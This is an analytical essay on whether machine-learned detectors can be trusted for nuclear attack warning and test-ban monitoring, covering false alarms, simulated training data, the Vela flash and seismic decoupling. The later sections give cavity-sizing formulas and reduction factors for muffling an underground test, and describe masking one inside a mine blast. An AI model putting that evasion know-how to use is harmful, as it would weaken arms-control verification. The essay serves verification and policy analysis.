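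Conventional attacks are a harder test than single launches because many missiles rise at once. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026), which a Washington think tank compiled from public reports, lists 15 Iranian attacks between January 2024 and June 2026. These attacks involved roughly 2,400 missiles, not counting one strike of unknown size, and more than half of the missiles were fired in the war of February to April 2026.

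The true number of missiles in an attack can be uncertain, which makes it harder to measure how many a detector missed. For Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, The Long War Journal gives about 120 ballistic missiles, while *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), gives more than 150 missiles, which may include cruise missiles. If the official count comes from the same satellites as the warning, it will omit any missile they missed, unless another sensor or the wreckage reveals it.

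American crews revised their training and software after Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, so Iran's second attack that October was close to a held-out test. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, an officer says the data were more accurate and the warnings earlier the second time. Ayre reports that one crew cut its processing time by more than 38 per cent while tracking nearly 200 missiles. Both articles rely on the Space Force's account of its own work, and neither gives a miss or false-alarm rate. Both attacks were also launched from Iran at Israel, so the second is little evidence of how the crews would do with missiles from a submarine in the Atlantic.

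Future missiles may also look different from past ones. Whiting says that China is developing gliding warheads and a weapon that partly orbits the Earth, which could approach from any direction and avoid American warning radars. The next American warning satellites are meant to detect "faster and dimmer missiles" (Sodders, 2026, *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*). A detector trained on today's brighter rockets might miss them, much as a network trained on Nevada's explosions might miss explosions elsewhere.

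### Where a missile is going and what it carries

When an alarm sounds, crews calculate the missile's path and likely impact area within minutes or even seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. Physics does much of the work. After its engine burns out, a ballistic missile coasts, and on a flat Earth without air it would travel a distance

$$R = \frac{v^2\sin 2\theta}{g}$$

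where $v$ is its speed at burnout, $\theta$ is the angle of its climb and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. An error of 1 per cent in the speed changes the distance by about 2 per cent. For a missile flying 1,600 kilometres, roughly as far as from Iran to Israel, that is 32 kilometres. Crews can compare the prediction with where the missile lands, so tracking has real ground truth. The formula doesn't work for a gliding warhead that turns in flight, and there are fewer real flights of those to learn from.

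Identifying the payload is much harder, because neither a rocket's exhaust nor its radar echo shows whether the warhead contains plutonium. A few missiles carried live nuclear warheads in tests during the 1950s and 1960s, before today's sensors existed. An American submarine fired one that exploded over the Pacific in May 1962, and China fired one across its own territory in October 1966.

In November 2024, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Russia had notified the United States shortly beforehand, and the impact confirmed that the warheads weren't nuclear. In a training set, this launch would have the label "conventional", but a nuclear strike with the same missile could have looked identical in flight. More launches of this kind wouldn't help a detector distinguish nuclear from conventional strikes, because the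 sensor data doesn't show which type of warhead a missile carries.

In practice, officers would infer the payload from who fired the missiles, how many there were and where they were going. They would assume that hundreds of Russian intercontinental missiles heading for North America were nuclear. Identifying the payload then becomes part of judging whether a nuclear attack is under way, and the chance of a correct warning is

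$$P(\text{warning}\mid\text{attack}) = P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{tracked}\mid\text{seen})\times P(\text{judged an attack}\mid\text{tracked})$$

If tests on real launches put each of the first two terms at 99 per cent, the system could still warn of anywhere from zero to 98 per cent of attacks, because no real attack has tested the last term. For a large attack, the first two terms would matter even less, since the sensors wouldn't have to catch every missile.

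A program that always reported "no nuclear attack" would have been right about all 6,000 launches in 2025. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that such easy successes could lead officers to overestimate a learned system's accuracy.

### Four false warnings

Crews have had to judge several alarms that looked like nuclear attacks. The four best-known false warnings each had a different cause.

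On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning centre, and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from an exercise had got into the computer that ran the live displays. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking with satellite and radar crews, who saw no missiles. A detector trained on earlier sensor data would have had no examples of exercise data to learn from. If it had been trained on simulated attacks, it would have had many, all labelled "attack", and would probably have confirmed the alarm.

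On 3 June 1980, American command posts received reports of incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one post to another. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was putting twos in place of zeros in routine messages. Officers found nothing in the sensor data and saw that the numbers made no sense. The same fault caused another false warning three days later, and engineers then traced it to the chip. Earlier data would not have prepared a detector for the first warning, though one retrained at once might have recognised the second.

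On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust and reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few, and he knew that the system was new. He reported a false alarm before radar could have detected any missiles, and radar later detected none. The satellites had been on regular duty for only about a year, so data from them for training a detector might not have included that alignment of sun, clouds and satellite.

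On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile fired from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The radar showed within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Earlier radar data would have included scientific rockets from the same site, though this one was larger and flew higher. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

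A better classifier of sensor data could have helped in 1983 and perhaps in 1995. It would not have prevented the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because those errors arose after the sensors had collected their data. Officers recognised both alarms as false by checking the original sensor data. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report and can't make this check, because his new learned system shows him only its conclusion.

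*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present the case for restraint. Sankaran wants it trained on earlier false alerts and failures. A 1980 US Senate report counted about 150 such alarms in eighteen months that officers had to assess as possible attacks.

Such an algorithm could learn to recognise recurring faults, but engineers usually fix a fault once they find it, so the next serious false warning is likely to have a new cause. More seriously, there are no true alerts to compare with the false ones. An algorithm trained only on false alerts could get a perfect score by calling every alert false, and it would then call a real attack false too. A rule that radars must confirm what satellites report, which Sankaran calls "dual phenomenology", would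 catch an error like the one in 1983 but not the one in 1995, when the radar was tracking a real rocket.

Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but his reasoning also relied on an untested assumption that a real attack would involve many missiles. A state might begin a war with only a few, aimed at the other side's leaders, and a detector that had learned his rule would classify that attack as a false alarm.

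### Training on simulated attacks

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the nuclear forces. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, on the proposal. He pointed out that no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so "training an algorithm for early warning means that you're relying entirely on simulated data". He said this "generates some risks" given the state of the technology at the time.

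Horowitz is right about judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, which the proposed system would have had to do. But "entirely" is too strong for early warning in general, because a program that detects launches can learn from thousands of real ones. Even a program that judges whether an attack has begun can learn from real examples of peacetime, and only its examples of attack are simulated.

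If every attack in the training data is simulated and every quiet day is real, however, a network may learn only to recognise simulations, as Jemberie's seismic classifier could have done. Such a network would score almost perfectly in testing but might miss a real attack, because the data would lack the traces of simulation it had learned to detect. Builders could reduce the risk by simulating peacetime too, or by adding simulated missiles to real recordings, as Carmichael's team did with explosions and earthquakes.

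Falcone and colleagues say that the simulation would also rely on intelligence about foreign missiles, and that mistakes in that intelligence would carry over into the detector. A system trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Falcone and colleagues also say that missile launches are too rare to provide good training data. That is hard to reconcile with 6,000 launches in a single year, though launches of intercontinental missiles, which matter most for a nuclear attack on the United States, are still rare.

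An attacker would also try to mislead the system. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone 2019), a master's thesis, describes an experiment in which an image network identified random static as a lion with more than 99 per cent confidence. A warning network might be just as confident when it misreads signals that an enemy has designed to imitate or hide a missile. Peacetime data can't show how well it would classify such signals.

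Some of the simulated data could come from wargames, in which officers and officials act out a crisis. According to Falcone, players don't feel the moral weight of using a real nuclear weapon, someone else usually plays the president, and the team playing the enemy may not think as the enemy would. The organisers may also reject that team's unexpected moves. In an American exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy destroyed much of the American force with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of what followed, so a detector trained on the second version would have learned from an enemy that mostly followed a script.

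Falcone also argues that wargames make nuclear war look too likely. Players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 sampled games, or about 8 per cent, but nobody has used them in a real nuclear crisis since 1945. The players may well have been too ready to use them, but this comparison doesn't show it, because even thirty real crises without nuclear use would be compatible with a rate of up to about 10 per cent.

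Armed forces routinely check warning equipment with test flights, exercises and simulated signals before relying on it. These checks can find faults in the equipment, but they can't show that the simulated attacks resemble a real one.

### The case for machine learning

Those who favour machine learning in attack warning mostly want it to reduce errors and save time, not to decide on retaliation. Falcone compares it to radiology, where neural networks have helped doctors miss fewer cancers. He argues that a network that removed false tracks from the screens would also make officers more alert. Fewer false alarms could therefore lead to fewer missed attacks, because operators who keep seeing reports of missiles that aren't there examine each report less carefully and may dismiss a real one.

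Messmer hopes that the time AI saves would give leaders longer to decide, but Sankaran thinks that AI might speed up an already highly automated system only slightly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) claims more broadly that AI "could enhance human control over nuclear weapons in appropriate contexts".

Engineers could test some of these benefits on real data by running a network alongside the existing system for years and checking how many false tracks it removed, how much time it saved, and whether it kept every known launch. Radiologists have images from many patients who had cancer, but there is no comparable record of real attacks for testing a network's judgement about an attack. A warning network can reduce its false alarms simply by requiring stronger evidence before it reports an attack, and engineers could use only simulated attacks to test how many real ones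 it would then miss.

The gain in alertness isn't certain either. Field describes a study of pilots who said they wouldn't believe an automated fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that hadn't existed. This tendency is known as automation bias, and Horowitz worries that because of it "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". If false alarms are rare, officers may examine each alarm more closely, as Falcone hopes, or they may stop doubting the system.

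Automated systems can also fail in war after years of testing. Messmer notes that American Patriot missile-defence units shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. Patriot's builders had plenty of real aircraft and missiles to test it on.

### What governments said in 2025 and 2026

Governments have said in general terms that they are bringing AI into this field, but not how well it works. In his March 2026 statement to the Senate, Whiting said Space Command had strengthened its "data-fusion, artificial intelligence, and machine learning" capabilities, but he gave no details. Later that year Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised those forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

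The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that early-warning sensors in the American nuclear command system already use simpler forms of AI. It doesn't specify whether the AI only detects launches, for which plenty of real data exist, or also helps to assess an attack.

Governments' promises mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as TechSpot reported. The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, as Messmer notes. A state could keep all these promises and still use a learned detector to warn its leader of incoming missiles.

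### Perimeter and the wait for an explosion

A state could avoid the hardest judgement by waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Field, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets if the system lost contact with the military leadership and detected signs of a nuclear explosion. The rockets would order the remaining missiles to launch as they flew across the country. Some reports suggest that Perimeter still exists.

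According to published accounts, Perimeter used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors. Its builders had better data on nuclear explosions than anyone has on nuclear missile attacks, because the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests. But it had stopped testing in the air in 1962, long before Perimeter entered service in about 1985. The builders could check the seismic sensors against later underground tests, but those tests provided little data on the pressure wave from a warhead exploding above a city. No test reproduced dozens of explosions within minutes, with some of the sensors destroyed.

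The combination of conditions was even harder to check. Suppose false signs of an explosion appear on one day in 1,000, and contact with the leadership fails equally often for reasons other than an attack. If the two are independent, they would coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But a large accidental explosion could also cut the lines to Moscow. If half of the false signs came with a loss of contact, the conditions would coincide on one day in 2,000, or about once every five and a half years. Records of nuclear tests can't show which figure is closer, because those explosions didn't harm the leadership or cut its telephone lines.

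The officers in the bunker were there to catch such a mistake, and leaders reportedly had to activate the system first. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would have acted on its own assessment of incoming missiles, possibly before any explosion. There are no real examples against which to check that assessment.

### The flash over the southern ocean

Satellites can also detect nuclear explosions by their light. An explosion in the air produces two flashes. The first is very brief, because the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it glows and hides the hotter fireball inside. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent and the fireball shines through. For explosions low in the atmosphere, the second flash peaks after about

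$$t \approx 0.042\,Y^{0.44}\ \text{seconds}$$

where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. That is about 0.04 seconds for one kiloton and 0.3 seconds for a hundred.

The United States launched its Vela satellites in the 1960s to watch for secret nuclear tests. By September 1979, their light sensors had recorded 41 double flashes that other evidence confirmed as nuclear explosions. On 22 September, an old Vela satellite recorded another double flash, apparently from the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. No state claimed responsibility, and suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

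A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite had two light sensors of different sensitivity, whose readings should have kept a steady relationship for any distant source but didn't during the second flash. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight near the sensors. Other government scientists disagreed, and some pointed to underwater sounds recorded at about the time of the flash. Researchers also found traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep, but American aircraft searched the air for radioactive debris and found none. In 2018 De Geer, who had argued for the suspected North Korean test of 2010, and a colleague re-examined the evidence and concluded that the flash was a nuclear explosion. Many specialists now agree, but there is still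 no ground truth.

Even if the 41 confirmed explosions accounted for every earlier double flash, the record would be compatible with up to 7 per cent of such signals having another cause. That share could also have been higher by 1979. France moved its tests underground after 1974, leaving China as the only country known to be testing in the air. If meteoroids produced false double flashes at a steady rate, these would have made up a larger share of the signals as real explosions became rarer.

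The Vela sensors had therefore proved able to recognise real explosions, but nobody had tested them on the alternative the panel proposed. The satellites had recorded many other odd flashes, and scientists could only guess which came from meteoroids. Nobody could retrieve the satellite to check whether its sensors had deteriorated. A learned detector trained on the 41 explosions would probably have classified the signal as nuclear, unless its builders had trained it to compare the two sensors' readings.

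American GPS satellites now carry light sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The last confirmed nuclear explosion in the air was a Chinese test in October 1980, so engineers have to check newer sensors against lightning, meteors and simulated flashes.

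## Whether real event data explain the difference in trust

Specialists had 41 confirmed nuclear explosions to compare with the flash that a Vela satellite recorded in 1979, and they still couldn't agree on what it was. Real examples evidently don't guarantee trust, yet people often cite the lack of them as the reason to distrust learned attack-warning detectors. In a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also names "a dearth of training data" as a barrier to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

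As a comparison with seismic detectors, the argument has four steps:

1. A learned detector deserves trust on a class of events only so far as people have measured it on real members of that class.
2. People have measured seismic detectors on real nuclear explosions.
3. Nobody has measured an attack-warning detector on a nuclear attack.
4. So attack-warning detectors deserve less trust than seismic ones.

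The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Measurement only sets the most trust a detector can justify, and a detector can do badly when measured, as Jemberie's classifier did on small events near North Korea's test site. The argument also needs the premise that the seismic detectors have done well. The best of them have, so this premise is easy to add. The objections to the existing premises are more serious.

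### Trusting what nobody has fully tested

Modern American nuclear weapons show that trust does not require measurement on the real thing. Miller, in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, writes that the United States has kept its confidence in its weapons since 1992 without any test that produced nuclear yield. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) expects to certify a new warhead, the W87-1, without such a test, although it uses new materials and manufacturing techniques.

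Physicists simulate how a warhead would explode and check the simulation piece by piece. In a hydrodynamic test, for example, they set off the weapon's ordinary explosives around a stand-in for the nuclear core and record how it implodes. Livermore carried out two major such tests for the W87-1 warhead in spring 2025. By the same reasoning, someone could trust an attack-warning detector if its sensors have tracked thousands of launches and its software has passed tests on millions of simulated attacks.

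The best reply is that physicists had real explosions to check their weapons simulations against. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says scientists still use data from the 928 nuclear tests in Nevada to validate and improve their models. Physicists adjusted numbers in the older design codes until the calculations matched the tests. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes the later approach as "science-based validated simulation", and the old tests provide part of that validation. The W87-1 is also a modification of an existing warhead, so physicists don't have to extrapolate far beyond designs that worked.

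Some specialists doubt that simulation can reach even that far. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* points out that some serious problems in past weapons were discovered only in nuclear tests. Officials quoted in Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) said they understood the weapons better than people had in the days of testing. Both could be right, since a physicist can understand a weapon much better than before and still overlook a fault that a test would have exposed.

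The Hiroshima bomb is a stronger counterexample, because nobody had exploded a bomb of that design before. It fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were sure enough of the physics to skip a full test. They did test the more complicated plutonium design in New Mexico before using it. So people can have good reason to trust an untested device if it is simple and they have measured the parts. This gives them little reason to trust an untested neural network, because it may have millions of fitted parameters and nobody can work out from physics how it will classify an unfamiliar input.

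The first step of the argument is therefore too strict. Trust can extend beyond measured cases as far as a well-checked theory connects them to new ones. The laws of motion, for example, connect a test flight to a hostile missile on a similar path. No comparable theory connects peacetime to the first minutes of a nuclear war. Unlike the plutonium in a simulation, an attacker can adapt to avoid detection, so those minutes would depend on what the attacker decided to do and on what the attacker thought the sensors would miss.

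### Explosions that somebody tries to hide

Researchers have evaluated seismic detectors on real nuclear explosions, but mostly on large ones at a few known sites, set off by states that made little effort to muffle them. A test-ban monitor most needs to detect explosions that a state has tried to muffle.

An ordinary underground test melts and crushes the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. A state that decouples a test avoids this fully only if the cavity is large enough for its wall to flex and spring back without breaking. A common rule of thumb is to keep the gas pressure $p$ below half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

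$$p \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho g h$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the rock, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the depth. The gas pressure depends on the yield divided by the cavity's volume. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the National Academies report that Liang drew on, one kiloton in salt a kilometre down needs a radius of about 25 metres. For a yield of $Y$ kilotons at that depth, this gives

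$$r \approx 25\,Y^{1/3}\ \text{metres}$$

In hard rock, a cavity for a one-kiloton explosion would mean digging out and hiding about 170,000 tonnes of rock. A cavity for a 100-ton explosion would need a radius of only about 12 metres and a tenth as much digging.

There are very few real decoupled explosions to learn from. The National Research Council discusses three nuclear ones in detail:

| Explosion | Yield | Cavity | Reduction in seismic waves |
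|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | In salt, left by an earlier nuclear explosion | About 72 times |
| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8–10 kilotons | In salt, left by an earlier nuclear explosion | 12–15 times |
| Mill Yard, United States, 1985 | Very small | In soft rock in Nevada | Uncertain |

Garbin's *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events* names two more American tests, Misty Echo and Mineral Quarry, which scientists instrumented to study partial decoupling. The Azgir cavity was too small for full decoupling. By the formula above, it had room for about three kilotons, so the explosion put too much strain on the wall. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, which had a magnitude of 4.06.

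These explosions also show how inaccurate a simulation can be when it is based on little real data. Just before Sterling, a computer calculation predicted that the cavity would weaken the waves by a factor of 125, but the measured factor was 72. Physicists later adjusted their codes to match Sterling, but the adjusted codes gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, where distant stations had measured 12 to 15. If a state had relied on those codes, its explosion would have produced waves about four times stronger than it expected.

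Even the measurements from Sterling needed correcting. The first analysis put the test's corner frequency, above which the waves get weaker, near 10 cycles a second, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* traced the discrepancy to noise that the first analysis had not properly accounted for.

Lop Nor and Punggye-ri have no thick salt, so a state that wanted to decouple a nuclear test there would have to use a cavity in hard rock. The only decoupled explosions in hard rock that the National Research Council cites were chemical ones of up to about ten tons, and the cavities reduced their seismic signals by a factor of 20 to 40. On public evidence, then, nobody has been able to measure how well a seismic detector performs on a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, just as nobody has measured how well a warning detector performs on a nuclear attack.

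Small chemical explosions can help fill this gap, because a decoupled explosion looks much like a smaller ordinary one. A fully decoupled 10-kiloton test would resemble 150 tons packed tightly in rock, so chemical explosions are reasonable substitutes for checking whether a network would detect the signal. Decoupling weakens rapid vibrations less than slow ones. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated reduction drops from a factor of about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles a second, which favours nearby stations. The Azgir result is a reason to be careful with these calculated figures.

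The shortage of data also affects a state that wants to cheat, because it can't be sure how well its cavity will muffle the explosion or whether cracks in the rock will let xenon out. The National Research Council thinks a state that wanted to avoid being caught would count on the cavity to reduce the seismic signal by a factor of at most 10 to 20 in hard rock, and would keep the yield below 500 tons. The chance of being caught can be enough to deter a test, even if nobody knows the monitor's exact miss rate. Doubts about the other side's sensors might also deter a missile attack, but once there is an alarm, they don't help a leader decide whether it is real.

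This still leaves room for cheating. A 500-ton test muffled by a factor of 20 would look like 25 tons, far below what the CTBTO claims to detect worldwide. Liang cites the National Academies' view that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs, so missing one could matter.

A state could also try to hide a nuclear test by setting it off during a large mine blast. Mines usually split a big charge into many small ones and fire them in sequence, which typically weakens the seismic waves by a factor of 30 to 100. A kiloton of mining explosive might therefore hide only a few tens of tons of nuclear yield, unless the state also muffled the test.

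In September 1979, the Soviet Union set off an explosion with a yield of about 300 tons in a Ukrainian coal mine. The explosion is sometimes cited as a successful concealment, but the National Research Council says seismometers did detect it. The Council cites a 1993 analysis that found the signal in recordings from NORSAR's array and gave it a magnitude of 3.3. The New York Times had reported the explosion a year before that analysis. The analysis therefore shows that the signal was in the recordings, but not that someone would have picked it out without knowing when and where to look.

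### What real launches leave out

Crews can test a warning detector on thousands of real launches, though nobody has tested one on a nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) repeats his 2019 claim that warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated data. He again treats a lack of nuclear attacks as a lack of launches.

The same confusion appears in the debate that Breaking Defense covered. Scharre's opponent, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI to recognise patterns in sensor data and work out flight paths faster, so that the president would have more time to think. Engineers could test much of that on real launches. Scharre worried about a crisis unlike anything in the training data, in which he expected an AI system to "fail catastrophically". His worry applies much more strongly to software that decides whether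 a group of missiles is a nuclear attack than to software that calculates where they will land. Real launches are therefore a good answer to the third step only for tracking.

Officers, like learned detectors, have no record on real nuclear attacks, so requiring one would rule out trusting either. Scharre argues that people can adapt to new conditions and AI can't. That is fair for a classifier trained for a single task, but it was too sweeping a claim about AI even in January 2025. The historical evidence for human judgement is also one-sided. Officers rightly rejected false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would have done just as well.

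So a lack of attack data can't by itself explain why people would rather leave this judgement to officers. One better reason is that an officer can look for evidence outside the system, as the crews did in 1979 when they called the radar and satellite stations. Another is that an officer can be asked to explain a conclusion.

Horowitz separates how well a technology works from how well people think it works. Early enthusiasm can lead people to trust it too much, and later they may trust it too little. He wants them to reach "calibration", where expectations match performance. Crews can calibrate their trust in missile-tracking software by comparing its predictions with impacts. They can't do the same for software that recognises a nuclear attack, because they have no performance to compare their expectations with, so nobody can tell whether they trust it too much or too little.

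Horowitz also gives a reason for optimism, which is that armed forces test their systems rigorously and "want their systems to work". This is good reason to expect them to find faults that tests can reproduce, but weaker reason to expect them to find a fault that would appear only in a real attack.

### Taking away the other grounds for trust

Test-ban monitors have several advantages besides real explosions to learn from. They have days to review an event, they share their data, and they can look for radioactive traces. We can judge how much each advantage matters by imagining monitoring without it.

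If states had to act on the IDC's automatic list within minutes, the loss of review time would hardly matter for an explosion as large as North Korea's in 2017. It would matter a great deal for small events, since more than half of the events on NET-VISA's list in 2018 and 2019 never reached the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 1997, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test under the Kara Sea, and the CIA took about ten weeks to drop the idea. With only minutes to decide, they would have concluded that it was a test. Extra time only helps if better evidence turns up, however, and it is still unclear after sixteen years what happened in North Korea in May 2010.

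Because the station that recorded the event belonged to the IMS, people outside the American government could compare the American accusation about Lop Nor with the network's data and point out what didn't fit. If only one government had been able to see the recordings, the accusation would have been almost impossible to check. The open data didn't establish what the event was, but they gave outsiders good reason to trust the American claim less.

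Attack warning has no such outside check, only the internal one between satellites and radars.

Without radioactive evidence, monitors would still detect explosions and distinguish most of them from earthquakes. They already accept North Korea's 2009 test as nuclear without such evidence. Losing it would matter most when a state denies a test, as China does. Radioactive evidence can also reduce trust when it disagrees with seismic evidence, as it did in May 2010.

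On-site inspection can't account for today's trust in monitoring, because it can't begin until the treaty is in force. Inspectors could then drill into a suspected cavity and bring up rock. *Fantasy physics for nuclear testers* (Cartlidge, 2014) quotes Matjaz Prah, who coordinated the CTBTO's inspection work, as saying that the right fission products in that rock would be "undeniable evidence" of a nuclear test. Clearing an innocent state would be much harder. Gordon Macleod, who led the design of a practice inspection in Jordan, pointed out that the accuser could always say the inspectors had looked in the wrong place.

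Like warning crews, inspectors have only ever practised. In an exercise in Jordan, about 40 scientists and technicians were to search roughly 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an imaginary explosion. One plan was for software to feed simulated radiation readings to their instruments. Still, it would be odd to doubt fission products in a drill core because no inspector had found any before. Nuclear physics connects them to an explosion, but no comparable theory lets warning crews infer an attacker's intentions from a pattern of launches.

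Finally, suppose that any event the IDC failed to screen out led automatically to sanctions. About a dozen events a day would qualify, nearly all of them innocent, yet North Korea would have come close to escaping sanctions in 2009 under the old surface-wave rule. Nobody would trust the software in that role, even though its record on real explosions would be the same as it is now. The treaty leaves the final judgment to states, and Prah calls that judgment "a political decision". This prevents automatic mistakes but lets governments with a stake in the answer decide what the evidence means.

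If nobody had ever recorded an explosion, seismologists could still use earthquakes to find out how faint a signal the network detects, and they would still expect explosions to make strong P waves and weak S waves. But they wouldn't have discovered that the surface-wave rule was wrong for small explosions in North Korea, or that the P/S ratio worked there. Recordings of nuclear tests matter most for deciding what kind of event produced a signal, which is the task the IDC automates least.

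NET-VISA was approved even though its developers and the IDC had evaluated it almost entirely on earthquakes. As far as is publicly known, the neural networks trained on thousands of recordings of nuclear tests are still research projects. If trust came mainly from nuclear data, those networks would probably be ahead of NET-VISA.

A defender of the four-step argument could answer that NET-VISA is meant to find seismic events of any kind, and that the IDC has measured its performance on many thousands of them. This is a good defence of the principle that detectors need real data, but it also means that the data behind the most trusted learned detector in this field came from earthquakes, and very little of it from nuclear explosions.

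### Trusting a detector and trusting a procedure

Trusting a detector's output means believing it when it reports an explosion or an attack. Trusting a decision procedure means expecting acceptable results from it even when the detector is wrong. In attack warning, suppose there are $\lambda$ false alarms a year and officers catch a share $q$ of them before anyone does something irreversible. The yearly rate of mistaken strikes is then

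$$M = \lambda\,(1-q)$$

If a detector raised one false alarm every ten years and officers caught nine in ten of them, a mistaken strike would happen about once a century. If the detector raised a false alarm every year but officers had enough time to catch 999 in 1,000, a mistaken strike would happen about once in a thousand years, so the procedure would be ten times safer despite the worse detector.

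Missile flight times and policy both limit how much time officers can have. Falcone and colleagues explain that in 1979 the United States adopted a launch-under-attack policy, which keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. They support the "decide-under-attack" alternative proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would stand even if the president died or lost contact with the forces. The president would then have less need to trust a detector within minutes, whether it had reported an attack or missed one.

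This depends on enough weapons surviving the first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations that suggest hundreds of American silo-based missiles probably would, but this is another important claim that nobody can check against a real attack. They also admit that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems at once and then cut communications. The procedure would then cause the kind of mistaken strike it was designed to prevent, because nobody could cancel the order.

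Horowitz similarly expects states that are confident they can strike back after an attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. He presents this as theory because there is too little evidence so far to test it. If he is right, a state's willingness to rely on a learned warning detector may depend more on how safe its submarines and missiles are from attack than on how well anyone has measured the detector's performance.

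Officers' ability to catch mistakes also depends on what they can see. The IDC's analysts can check NET-VISA against the recordings, but in Falcone and colleagues' hypothetical case, the sergeant sees only the software's conclusion. Scharre warns that years of accurate results in peacetime could also lead people to stop checking. Suppose a new detector cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, but officers trusted it so much that they caught only 90 per cent of false alarms instead of 99. Mistaken strikes would still average one a century.
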